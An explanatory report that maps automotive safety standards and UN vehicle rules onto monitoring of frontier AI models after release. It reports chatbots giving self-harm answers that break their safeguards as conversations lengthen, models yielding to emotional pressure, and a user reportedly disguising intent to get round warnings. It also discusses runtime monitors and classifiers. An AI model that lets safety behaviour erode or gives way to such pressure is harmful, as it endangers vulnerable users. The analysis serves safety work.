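# What automotive safety standards imply for monitoring frontier AI models after deployment

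## Road-vehicle safety standards and frontier models: the background

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. No manufacturer can test such a system against every situation it will meet on the road, so some failures appear only after customers start using it. Over the past decade, standards bodies and governments have therefore written rules that require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use, make sure that a vehicle moves to a safer state when it reaches its limits, and use what they learn in redesign.

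Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise a similar problem. The company that trains a model, its developer, tests it before release, but people then use it in ways the testers never tried, such as reading medical scans or running other software unattended overnight. The vehicle rules are therefore worth studying as a possible pattern for monitoring these models after release. Some of the rules' mechanisms might need only modest changes, while others depend on facts specific to cars.

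ISO 21448, the vehicle standard closest to the problem, shows most clearly why release testing falls short. Under it, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has yet identified them. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that engineers can evaluate the known hazardous scenarios explicitly and change the design. For the unknown ones, engineers can only argue statistically that any that remain are rare, which requires a great deal of driving in a representative mix of conditions. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed the known ways of reducing the required distance and found substantial shortcomings in all of them. They add that, for highly automated vehicles, the usual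 calculation gives a distance that nobody could feasibly drive before release. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from customers' vehicles.

Aviation and medicine have older traditions of monitoring products in use, but few industries have written rules for machine-learned systems that act on their own among the public. The rules for road vehicles are probably the fullest. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, nevertheless judged that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising that a learned system's behaviour depends on data and in covering the whole life cycle. Their survey came out a month before the first automotive specification on AI and well before the United Nations rules of 2026, so part of that gap may have closed.

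### Four standards and their limits

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The malfunction could be a burnt-out chip in a brake controller or an error in its programming. Engineers who apply the standard assume that the function would be safe if it worked as designed.

For systems that rely on sensors and complex algorithms, that assumption often fails. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The sign triggers an existing weakness in the system's perception, although nothing has broken. ISO 21448 calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides these weaknesses into incomplete requirements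 and technical limits of the system. Most language model failures look similar, in that the servers run correctly and the software does what its programmers wrote, but the answer is wrong. This is the main reason to start a comparison from ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the first full edition in June 2022. The full edition extended the scope to every level of driving automation and added Clause 13, on the operation phase. The clause exists because a release decision can go out of date if the manufacturer discovers a hazard it had not identified, or if the traffic rules or surroundings it assumed change. Betschinske and colleagues mention that manufacturers can also use field monitoring to check whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate.

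A manufacturer that has agreed to follow the standard is bound only by its normative clauses. Betschinske and colleagues count nine of these, Clauses 5 to 13, which run from specification through testing to operation. The four annexes are informative, which means that they advise. To conform, as Reichenbächer and colleagues explain, the manufacturer must achieve the objectives stated in each normative clause and document the proof in what ISO calls work products. One objective of Clause 13 is to define a field monitoring process before release, so the manufacturer must have such a process. The clause is much less specific about what the process should record. For higher levels of automation, it notes only that an on-board data recorder may be necessary.

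The standard also leaves the numbers open. One annex gives a worked example for the emergency brake, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct. The total distance *M* that all vehicles drive in a year, divided by the number *A* of rear-end collisions in that year, gives the average distance between such collisions, *B* = *M*/*A*. The brake passes if it brakes without cause no more often than once in that distance. This benchmark is cautious in one way, since many needless stops end without a crash. But because the annex is informative rather than binding, a manufacturer may choose a different benchmark, based on a different principle of acceptable risk, if it can justify the choice.

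ISO 21448 leaves a key term undefined, which limits what anyone can borrow from it. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the phrase "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. They propose defining it as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard. The gap may matter little in practice for cars, because people can recognise a vehicle behaving dangerously, but someone monitoring a model that writes text would have to decide what counts as hazardous behaviour before counting instances of it.

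The other limit is scope. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising a driver-assistance system. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. Yet much of what AI developers monitor for is deliberate misuse, such as requests for help with fraud or a cyberattack. The standard offers very little guidance on this, though it offers a good deal on a model's own errors.

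UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), dates from 17 March 2023. The standard's central requirement is a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The manufacturer breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. It can also attach a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold, so that field data can show a claim to be false.

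UL (2023) illustrates such an argument with an example from the standard's scope. Suppose a manufacturer specifies that its vehicle will not drive in snow. The safety case must still cover snow, because it may fall unforecast in the middle of a trip. The manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. It also has to argue, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in that location for the added risk of such stops to be acceptable. A manufacturer that excludes a condition therefore has to show that the exclusion is itself safe. An AI developer that forbids a use in its terms of service has usually done the first half of this work, which is to exclude the use. The second half would be an argument about what happens when people try the forbidden use anyway.

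UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case must address, but UL says it sets no performance criteria or acceptable level of risk. UL also describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. An assessor's finding that a vehicle conforms means that the manufacturer made the required argument well, which is weaker than finding that the vehicle is safe enough. The standard also doesn't cover whether human supervisors do their job effectively, which leaves a gap for any AI product whose safety depends on a person checking its work.

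ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the four documents and the only one with AI in its title. It covers AI inside safety-related vehicle systems and describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use in its safety argument. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning, but ISO states that it does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, the technology inside every frontier model. It is therefore less useful here than a reader might expect from its title.

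ISO has marked both of the newer documents "to be revised", *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) on 14 October 2025 and the AI specification on 10 February 2026. Both remain in force until ISO replaces them.

### From standard to law

An ISO standard is not binding by itself. It gains force when a contract requires it, as when a carmaker imposes it on a supplier, or when a law refers to it. Legal references vary in strength, and Putze and colleagues give two examples. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the people who audit a manufacturer to be competent in ISO 21448 but does not require the manufacturer to comply with it. Germany's ordinance on autonomous driving goes further. It requires a state-of-the-art safety assessment and accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient proof, though a manufacturer could in principle satisfy the law another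 way.

The European Union has binding law on automated driving. Regulation 2022/1426, which applies directly in every member state, sets the procedures and technical specifications that authorities use to approve the automated driving systems (ADS) of fully automated vehicles.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. It adopted two because countries regulate vehicles in two ways, under two treaties. The EU, Japan and South Korea require an authority to approve a vehicle type before anyone sells it, and they belong to a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's approvals. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. These two countries and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which the EU has also joined.

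Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under the 1998 agreement and does not regulate manufacturers directly. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes it as a harmonised technical standard, which means each country decides whether and how to write it into domestic law. Nobody can enforce the text in a country until that country completes its own rulemaking. Canada's transport department consulted on the draft in spring 2026 and has signalled that it will write the regulation into Canadian law.

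UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement, will be binding, but it is not yet in force and its number is provisional. The United Nations (2026) treaty notice, dated 30 July 2026, calls the text a draft. The regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by 30 January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force that day, except for parties that have given notice that they disagree or do not intend to apply it. In the EU, publication in the Official Journal then completes the transfer into EU rules, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). Many accounts of the June vote left out these steps. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both reported that entry into force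 was expected in about a month, which the treaty procedure rules out for No. 185.

Both texts require a safety case, a safety management system, and post-release monitoring and reporting to authorities. A safety management system is the organisation, roles and processes by which a manufacturer manages safety over a product's whole life, including, for example, who investigates a crash report and who has the authority to order a software change. Sandhu and colleagues note that auditors must examine this system and that its obligations also extend to suppliers and software developers. The safety case and the management system can fail in different ways. A company can have a persuasive safety case for one vehicle but nobody whose job is to notice when field data contradict it, or it can run an orderly safety department around a product whose central safety claim is wrong.

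### Two loops

"Monitoring in use" covers two activities that differ in speed, in who performs them and in what they can catch.

One loop runs inside a single vehicle and takes seconds. The system checks its own condition and surroundings. When it detects a fault, a weakness or the limit of the conditions it was built for, either the driver must take over or the system must move to a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces risk when the trip cannot continue. ISO 21448 calls this response the fallback. A typical cause is a sensor blocked by ice.

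In the other loop, the manufacturer collects and analyses data from across the fleet and decides whether the safety case still holds. If it does not, the manufacturer changes the software, the operating conditions or the instructions to users. This takes days at best and often months. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers this loop.

Strictly, "runtime assurance" means only the loop inside the vehicle, where a monitor watches a system as it operates and switches to a trusted fallback when the system crosses a limit. A looser use includes the fleet loop. This is convenient for AI models, since much of the work on them after release happens at fleet level. However, a company with excellent but slow fleet-level monitoring could use the term loosely and leave the impression that something would also stop a failure as it happened.

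The vehicle loop can respond only to problems that it detects. An emergency braking system that mistakes a sign for a car doesn't detect its error, and its software treats the event as a prevented collision. An engineer looking at fleet data could see that many cars brake hard at the same empty spot, a pattern that no single vehicle can detect. The loops also feed each other. Every time the fast loop acts, it produces data for the slow one. Reichenbächer and colleagues list the events that an on-board recorder can capture for later analysis: emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by the driver, and trips that ended in a minimal risk condition.

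Frontier models have rough counterparts to both the fast and the slow loop. For the fast loop, a developer can run a second, smaller model that reads a conversation as it unfolds and halts the answer if it turns dangerous, although halting an answer is simpler than stopping a truck on a motorway. For the slow loop, the developer can search millions of past conversations for a pattern of failure and retrain the model. How well either loop works depends on what the developer can see.

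### How a frontier model reaches its users

A car manufacturer sells one kind of product and can build a recorder into it. A frontier model reaches people by several routes, often at the same time, and what can be observed after release depends on the route. The company that builds the model into a product or service is its deployer, and may also be its developer.

| Route | Who runs the model | What the developer can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
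|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The developer, who is also the deployer | Conversations, account history, ratings, complaints | What the user does with an answer |
| Programming interface | The developer or a cloud provider, on behalf of a deployer | Requests and responses, where contracts allow | Who the end user is, and the rest of the deployer's product |
| Agent, which acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line | The developer, a cloud provider or the deployer | Actions the model requested and results that came back to it | Effects that no tool reported back |
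| Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing, by default | All use, including use of altered copies |

When a business uses a model through a large cloud provider, the provider may hold the logs and the developer may never receive them. Some business customers also negotiate terms under which nobody stores their requests. In such cases the business deploying the model is often the only party that could connect an answer to its consequences, and it may be a small firm with no safety staff. The vehicle rules deal with divided knowledge by making the manufacturer answerable and extending its safety management system to suppliers. With AI, the information would have to travel the other way, from the business customer back to the developer.

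Cars and hosted AI models also yield different kinds of data. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, say that collecting data from customers' cars is constrained in practice by the available sensors, storage space, wireless bandwidth and the protection of personal data. Most of these constraints don't apply to a hosted AI model, because every word already passes through a data centre. Privacy still does, and it is probably a harder problem with private conversations than with braking records. The model's developer also lacks data on outcomes. A car's sensors register a collision, but a chat log doesn't show that a reader followed bad advice about a medicine unless the reader comes back and mentions it.

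Models with downloadable weights are the extreme case, because the developer gets no data from their use unless users volunteer reports, and it cannot update or recall copies that others already hold. Many people who download weights train them further for their own purposes, so the model in use may no longer be the one the developer released. Ullrich and colleagues argue, in the context of driving, that such fine-tuning changes a system's behaviour enough to make all earlier validation obsolete. They say whoever fine-tunes a model needs fresh evidence of its safety, based on the new task and data. That duty would fall on a manufacturer in the case of a car, but with an open model it may fall on a single programmer unknown to the developer.

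## Triggering conditions: what sets off a failure in a system working as designed

When a system fails with every part working as built, an engineer has to look for the cause in the situation the system was in. ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for the feature of that situation that set off the failure. Much of the work under the standard consists of finding these conditions.

### From trigger to harm

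ISO describes a causal chain that begins with a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts a reaction in the system. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. The vehicle then behaves hazardously. If this happens where it could hurt someone, it is a hazardous event, and harm follows if nobody controls the event in time.

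In ISO's example of the emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the functional insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the perception software. The hazardous behaviour is hard braking for no reason. It only startles the driver on an empty road, but it becomes a hazardous event if a van is close behind, and the outcome then depends on how quickly the van's driver reacts. Separating these steps shows the manufacturer where it can intervene, for example by retraining the software to recognise the sign or by limiting how hard the car brakes when only one sensor reports an obstacle.

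ISO's example doesn't identify what about the sign caused the error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that a trigger is usually a combination, such as an obstacle with an unusual appearance in bad weather. They add that it matters how long an error lasts. If a detector misses an obstacle briefly, the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards, but if the misses continue as the car approaches, it may crash. They therefore define hazardous errors as patterns, such as the total time the detector missed the obstacle. ISO likewise allows for several conditions that build up gradually.

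### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO defines misuse as use that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. It can come from simple overconfidence in the product.

Direct misuse can be a triggering condition. If a driver in a city switches on a function meant for highways, the car may fail to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse doesn't cause the system's error but makes the consequences worse. In ISO's example, a driver falls asleep while supervising an assistance system, so nobody corrects its mistakes.

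A manufacturer can add a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention, but ISO describes how this protection can also fail. For harm to occur, the driver must be inattentive, some condition must prevent the camera from detecting this, and another condition must send the car along a wrong path. If these were independent, their combined probability would be the product of three small numbers, but often they won't be independent. For example, a long drive at night makes drivers drowsy, and darkness can impair both the road-facing and driver-facing cameras.

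### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four numbered areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) list in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the system handles it, and the engineers know this | Area 2: the engineers know that the system can fail here |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the system would handle it, but nobody has considered it | Area 3: the system can fail here, and nobody has noticed yet |

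The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A known hazardous scenario counts as known and safe once engineers have shown that a design change or a restriction on where the system operates deals with it. Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis on paper, simulation, and driving on tracks and roads, and the manufacturer keeps looking after release through field monitoring.

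Each discovery moves a scenario from the unknown hazardous area to the known one. A list of known triggers may therefore be growing because the manufacturer is searching well, or short because it has hardly looked. What is known also differs between manufacturers, so a trigger that one company fixed years ago can still be unknown to its competitor.

### How engineers find triggers

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a detailed example, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020). It uses the 2019 preliminary version of the standard to analyse a generic "highway chauffeur", a system that drives on highways while a person stays ready to take over.

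The analysis first described the system's sensors and algorithms and identified four hazards, including leaving the lane and changing into an occupied lane. It then examined the components and the driver's tasks for conditions that could lead to those hazards. It found 59 potential triggers related to the system's limits and 22 related to foreseeable misuse, and listed 126 example measures against them. Nobody tested any of the 81 triggers in simulation or on a road, so in ISO's vocabulary they remain "potential" triggering conditions until someone establishes that they can cause a hazardous reaction.

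Crash records helped Becker and colleagues identify triggers they might otherwise have missed. When lane markings are poor, a common technique is to follow the vehicle ahead. Records of fatal crashes include drivers who swerve, so they identified a trigger in which the system follows an erratic driver out of the lane. They proposed checking the lead vehicle's path against surrounding landmarks.

Becker and colleagues also asked industry experts how their organisations search. The experts mentioned guided brainstorming, accident reconstruction and lessons from earlier products. They combine methods. For example, a test drive might turn up a new kind of scenario by chance, and engineers then run many variations of it in simulation. The experts thought it unlikely that anyone would ever find all the unknown hazardous scenarios. They also excluded intentional abuse, such as attaching an object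 to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for the driver's hands.

In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied a smaller system in more detail, the emergency brake of a robot vehicle that detects obstacles with four laser scanners. They built a database of potential triggers, arranged from broad categories such as weather down to specific conditions such as heavy snow. They added these triggers one at a time to a simple scenario in which the robot drives towards a fixed object.

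The robot brakes when the object is closer than a calculated minimum distance:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *ρa*)² / 2*b*

Here *v* is the speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the greatest acceleration possible during the response time, and *b* the braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. If heavy rain made the road slippery enough to halve the braking to 2.5 m/s², the robot would need about 65 metres under the same assumptions. Its software would still wait until 40 metres to brake, even with every component working as designed.

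Expósito Jiménez and colleagues filled in a row of an analysis sheet for each trigger. The row for heavy fog, defined as visibility below 0.2 km, lists the cause (the scanners may register fog particles as objects) and the consequence (unnecessary braking). It also includes ratings for severity and exposure (how often the situation is likely to arise), the intended reaction, whether the robot deviates from it, and a possible remedy. Adding one trigger at a time makes causes easier to identify, but it can miss the combinations that Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe.

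The search for triggering conditions is less settled than these examples may suggest. According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, ISO 21448 suggests analysing the system's architecture for insufficiencies but provides no concrete method. Wan (2025) states more bluntly, in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis co-supervised by a Mercedes-Benz engineer, that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. Wan proposes a formal map of scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres from which software can generate candidate triggering conditions. The car industry can offer AI developers a useful vocabulary and some good checklists, but not a proven search procedure.

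### A worked example: safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI described a failure in ChatGPT that fits the SOTIF chain unusually well. OpenAI said that the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

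On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their son on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

In OpenAI's account, the trigger is a long conversation with someone at risk. No single message has to be unusual, which matches ISO's allowance for conditions that build up gradually. The functional insufficiency is that trained behaviour weakens over a long exchange, which is a performance limit. OpenAI also reported a separate weakness in the classifier, a program meant to block unsafe answers, which sometimes underestimates how serious the content is. This combination resembles ISO's example of the driver-monitoring camera, because one weakness produces the error and another lets it through.

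The hazardous behaviour is an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules on self-harm. Such an answer might not harm a novelist researching a scene, but it is a hazardous event if the reader is suicidal.

Misuse is harder to classify. OpenAI's terms forbid asking for advice on suicide, so such a request could count as direct misuse. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's reply to the Raine lawsuit attributed the harm partly to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use". *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, in The Decoder, adds that the company argued Raine had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings. If he did, the closest vehicle case may be a driver who fools the steering-wheel sensor, which NHTSA's experts excluded as abuse. But requests for advice on suicide seem foreseeable in general. OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions,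 so it must have expected people to ask for them.

Something like indirect misuse also occurs with chatbots. Users are supposed to judge a chatbot's answers, much as a driver supervises a driver-assistance system, but someone in crisis may be unable to. If they confide only in the chatbot, nobody else will judge the answers for them. ISO assumes that indirect misuse cannot contribute to the system's error. That assumption fails here because relying on the chatbot for weeks lengthens the conversation, which weakens the safeguards, and also keeps away the people who might have noticed a problem.

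The missing safeguard was a reliable way to bring in another person. ChatGPT already suggested hotlines and encouraged breaks during very long sessions, but both depended on the user to act. OpenAI sent conversations about harming other people to human reviewers. For self-harm, it said only that it was exploring ways to contact someone the user trusts. The lawsuit suggests that detection was not the whole problem, since OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, according to the family's figures in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that these systems tracked the teen's decline but never stopped it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says it directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s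 Death by Suicide* (2025).

A SOTIF-style register could have recorded the failure as follows. Most fields come from the sheet that Expósito Jiménez and colleagues used, with fields added for misuse, safeguards and reproduction.

| Field | Entry as of 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Many messages over a long period with a user who has shown suicidal intent. Length at which failures begin: not published |
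| Status | General pattern confirmed by the developer; exact conditions unknown |
| Functional insufficiency | Safety training weakens as the conversation grows; the blocking classifier sometimes underestimates severity |
| Hazardous behaviour | An answer that violates the developer's rules on self-harm |
| Direct misuse | Requests that the terms of service forbid but the developer expects |
| Indirect misuse | Reliance on the chatbot in place of people who could intervene |
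| Severity | Highest category: possible death |
| Exposure | Not published |
| Intended reaction | Decline, respond with support and refer to real-world help, at any length of conversation |
| Existing safeguards | Automatic blocking, hotline referrals, reminders to take breaks |
| Missing safeguard | Contact with another person when the risk persists |
| Reproduction | Scripted long conversations, each run many times, with the failure rate recorded by message number |
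| Planned remedy | Strengthen safeguards within and across conversations; adjust the classifier's thresholds; explore trusted contacts |

### What changed after August 2025

A week after the statement, OpenAI filled in some of the gaps. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would introduce parental controls and route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

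OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first estimate of exposure. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by the following February. If the rate held, about 1.35 million people would be having such conversations each week. That figure includes short conversations as well as long ones, so it's an upper estimate of exposure to this trigger.

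The October figures also indicate why such failures are hard to find in the field. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier that caught all of these and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would still produce about 20 false alarms for every correct one.

OpenAI also built a new test set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by a further 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. The October and May results must come from different tests, since a rate of 95% cannot rise by half. If the 50% is a relative increase, the model gave the intended response at most two-thirds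 of the time on the newer test before the update. Both tests contain deliberately hard cases, so neither rate describes ordinary use. But without the starting rate and the length of the conversations, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the original problem remains.

The May update also dealt with risks that emerge across separate chats. A specialised model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time when a serious concern arises. This widens the triggering condition in the original entry, because a user could still be at risk after starting a new chat, where the model could no longer see the earlier warning signs.

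The closest thing to the missing safeguard also arrived in May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name someone the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Its main weakness is probably that users have to sign up, because people who have withdrawn from everyone around them may be the least likely to name a contact. The legal disputes have meanwhile grown to include lawsuits against OpenAI by eight US states over ChatGPT's safety, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026).

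Researchers outside OpenAI have tested whether conversation length is the trigger. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 profiles of virtual patients and had another model play them in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. The patient either followed a fixed script of rising distress or adapted to each answer and pressed on any sign of weakness. The models broke a boundary at similar rates in both conditions, but after an average of 9.21 turns with the script and 4.64 with the adaptive patient.

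These failures therefore depend on the kind of pressure as well as the length of the conversation. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the drift to the models' attempts to comfort the user. If long text itself weakens safety training, a developer could repeat the safety instructions at intervals, but if models give way to emotional pressure, the developer needs to train them on conversations that apply it. The experiment is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's case, however. Cheng and colleagues tested no OpenAI models, and they counted a promise such as "you will definitely be fine" as a breach, which is far milder than helping someone harm themselves.

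### Why triggers in language are harder to record

Engineers can often describe a driving trigger in numbers. *When and How Severely* (2026) sets a separate limit on sensor noise for each of six driving scenarios, and finds that a single overall limit was too cautious for four of them. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines physical parameters of the road and surroundings with 21 driving behaviours to generate families of test scenarios, each with criteria for passing. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) stores each failure of a navigation system as a coded layout that another engineer can rerun in the simulator.

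Conversations have no agreed set of parameters like these. A developer can count the messages, but Cheng and colleagues' results show how much the count leaves out, and there is no standard unit for emotional pressure. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways prompts fail into six groups, one of which covers context and memory. These categories help people group similar failures, but they don't indicate how far a conversation can change before the failure disappears, the way a limit such as "visibility below 0.2 km" does for fog.

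Saving the exact text solves only part of the problem, because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. The same conversation can end safely on one run and badly on the next. Researchers therefore repeat their tests. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used 2,000 runs per model for each of two kinds of harm. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) ran its long conversations with 50 random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices). It found that a safe first answer did not reliably predict safe behaviour later.

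For a language model, a register should record a trigger as a failure rate over a stated number of runs. Suppose a conversation leads to a dangerous answer 2% of the time. The chance that fifty independent runs would all miss the problem is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A developer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The entry also has to name the model version and the safeguards around it, since an update to either can change the rate.

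Automated driving has some of the same difficulties. Perception software also makes intermittent errors, and "unusual appearance", one of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's examples, is no easier to quantify than emotional pressure. Cars are still the easier case, mainly because many of their triggers, such as rain, fog and darkness, are physical conditions that people already knew how to measure.

### What a shared register could do

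Even without precise parameters, developers could use a shared register to warn each other about failures they had found. After OpenAI's statement, any chatbot developer had reason to run long conversations with simulated users in distress. A register would make such warnings routine and record which developers had tested for the problem and on which models. It could also keep old triggers on the list of tests for each new model.

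Existing collections cover parts of this. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies largely on news stories, can show that a type of failure has hurt people, but a news story rarely contains the full conversation, the model version or a failure rate. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, can produce an exact input and a measured rate of success, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. But it doesn't show how often real users encounter the trigger or what happens to them, and red teams spend much of their time on deliberate attacks, which SOTIF leaves out. A register would be most useful if it linked each reported harm to a trigger that others could test.

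Three obstacles are more serious than the lack of parameters. Detailed entries could help people who want to break the safeguards, so the public version would probably have to describe only the type of trigger, while vetted testers received the exact text. Real conversations about suicide are also intensely private, which is a reason to store simulated ones that produce the same failure. Finally, an entry could be used against the developer in court, because it would be hard to argue that a use was unforeseeable if the developer's own dated entry described it.

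In NHTSA's study, Becker and colleagues analysed a generic system, so they could publish their list of triggers without exposing any manufacturer's data or admitting a fault in any product. A government institute could start by doing the same for a generic chatbot or agent, publishing the potential triggers and leaving each developer to test its own models against them.

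## Operating limits and fallback to a safer state

When engineers find a trigger they cannot fix, they can try to keep the system away from it. For example, if a vehicle's laser scanners register fog as an obstacle, the manufacturer can specify that the vehicle does not drive in fog. A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer specifies that it can operate. The restriction only helps if the vehicle can detect the fog in time and respond safely.

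### How a vehicle monitors its limits

An operational design domain (ODD) can set limits of place, time and weather. ISO also includes the state of the system itself, including its speed, computing capacity and sensing capability. A car can therefore leave its ODD even if the road hasn't changed, for instance when mud covers a camera.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's law on fully automated vehicles, lets the manufacturer set the limits of the system's operational design domain but requires the system to recognise them. The original text lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. The system must determine whether it may switch on, respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate when it is about to leave this domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for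 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN technical regulation also asked manufacturers to describe the traffic and other road users their system can handle.

A car can check many of these conditions with equipment that works independently of the software that plans its route. For example, it can compare its position with a map and measure rain with a dedicated sensor. Fog is harder to detect, and no single instrument measures "traffic context".

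What happens at the limit depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At the three levels where the duty shifts from driver to system, ISO's version of the scale divides the work as follows.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user |
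| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

At Level 2 the driver has to notice problems without any prompt. At Level 3 the system monitors the road and prompts a fallback-ready user to take over. ISO defines a fallback-ready user as someone who can intervene within a time appropriate to whatever they are doing instead of driving. Someone answering emails needs longer than someone looking out of the window, so the system has to prompt them earlier. At Level 4 the system performs the fallback itself, so a passenger can sleep.

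A Level 3 user may not respond, so a manufacturer that relies on a human fallback must also build an automatic one. The UN rules require the vehicle to bring itself to a safe state if the user doesn't respond, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, imposes a similar duty on new vehicle types from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that a Level 3 vehicle must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it stops in its lane. The system then stays off until someone restarts the vehicle.

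### The minimal risk condition

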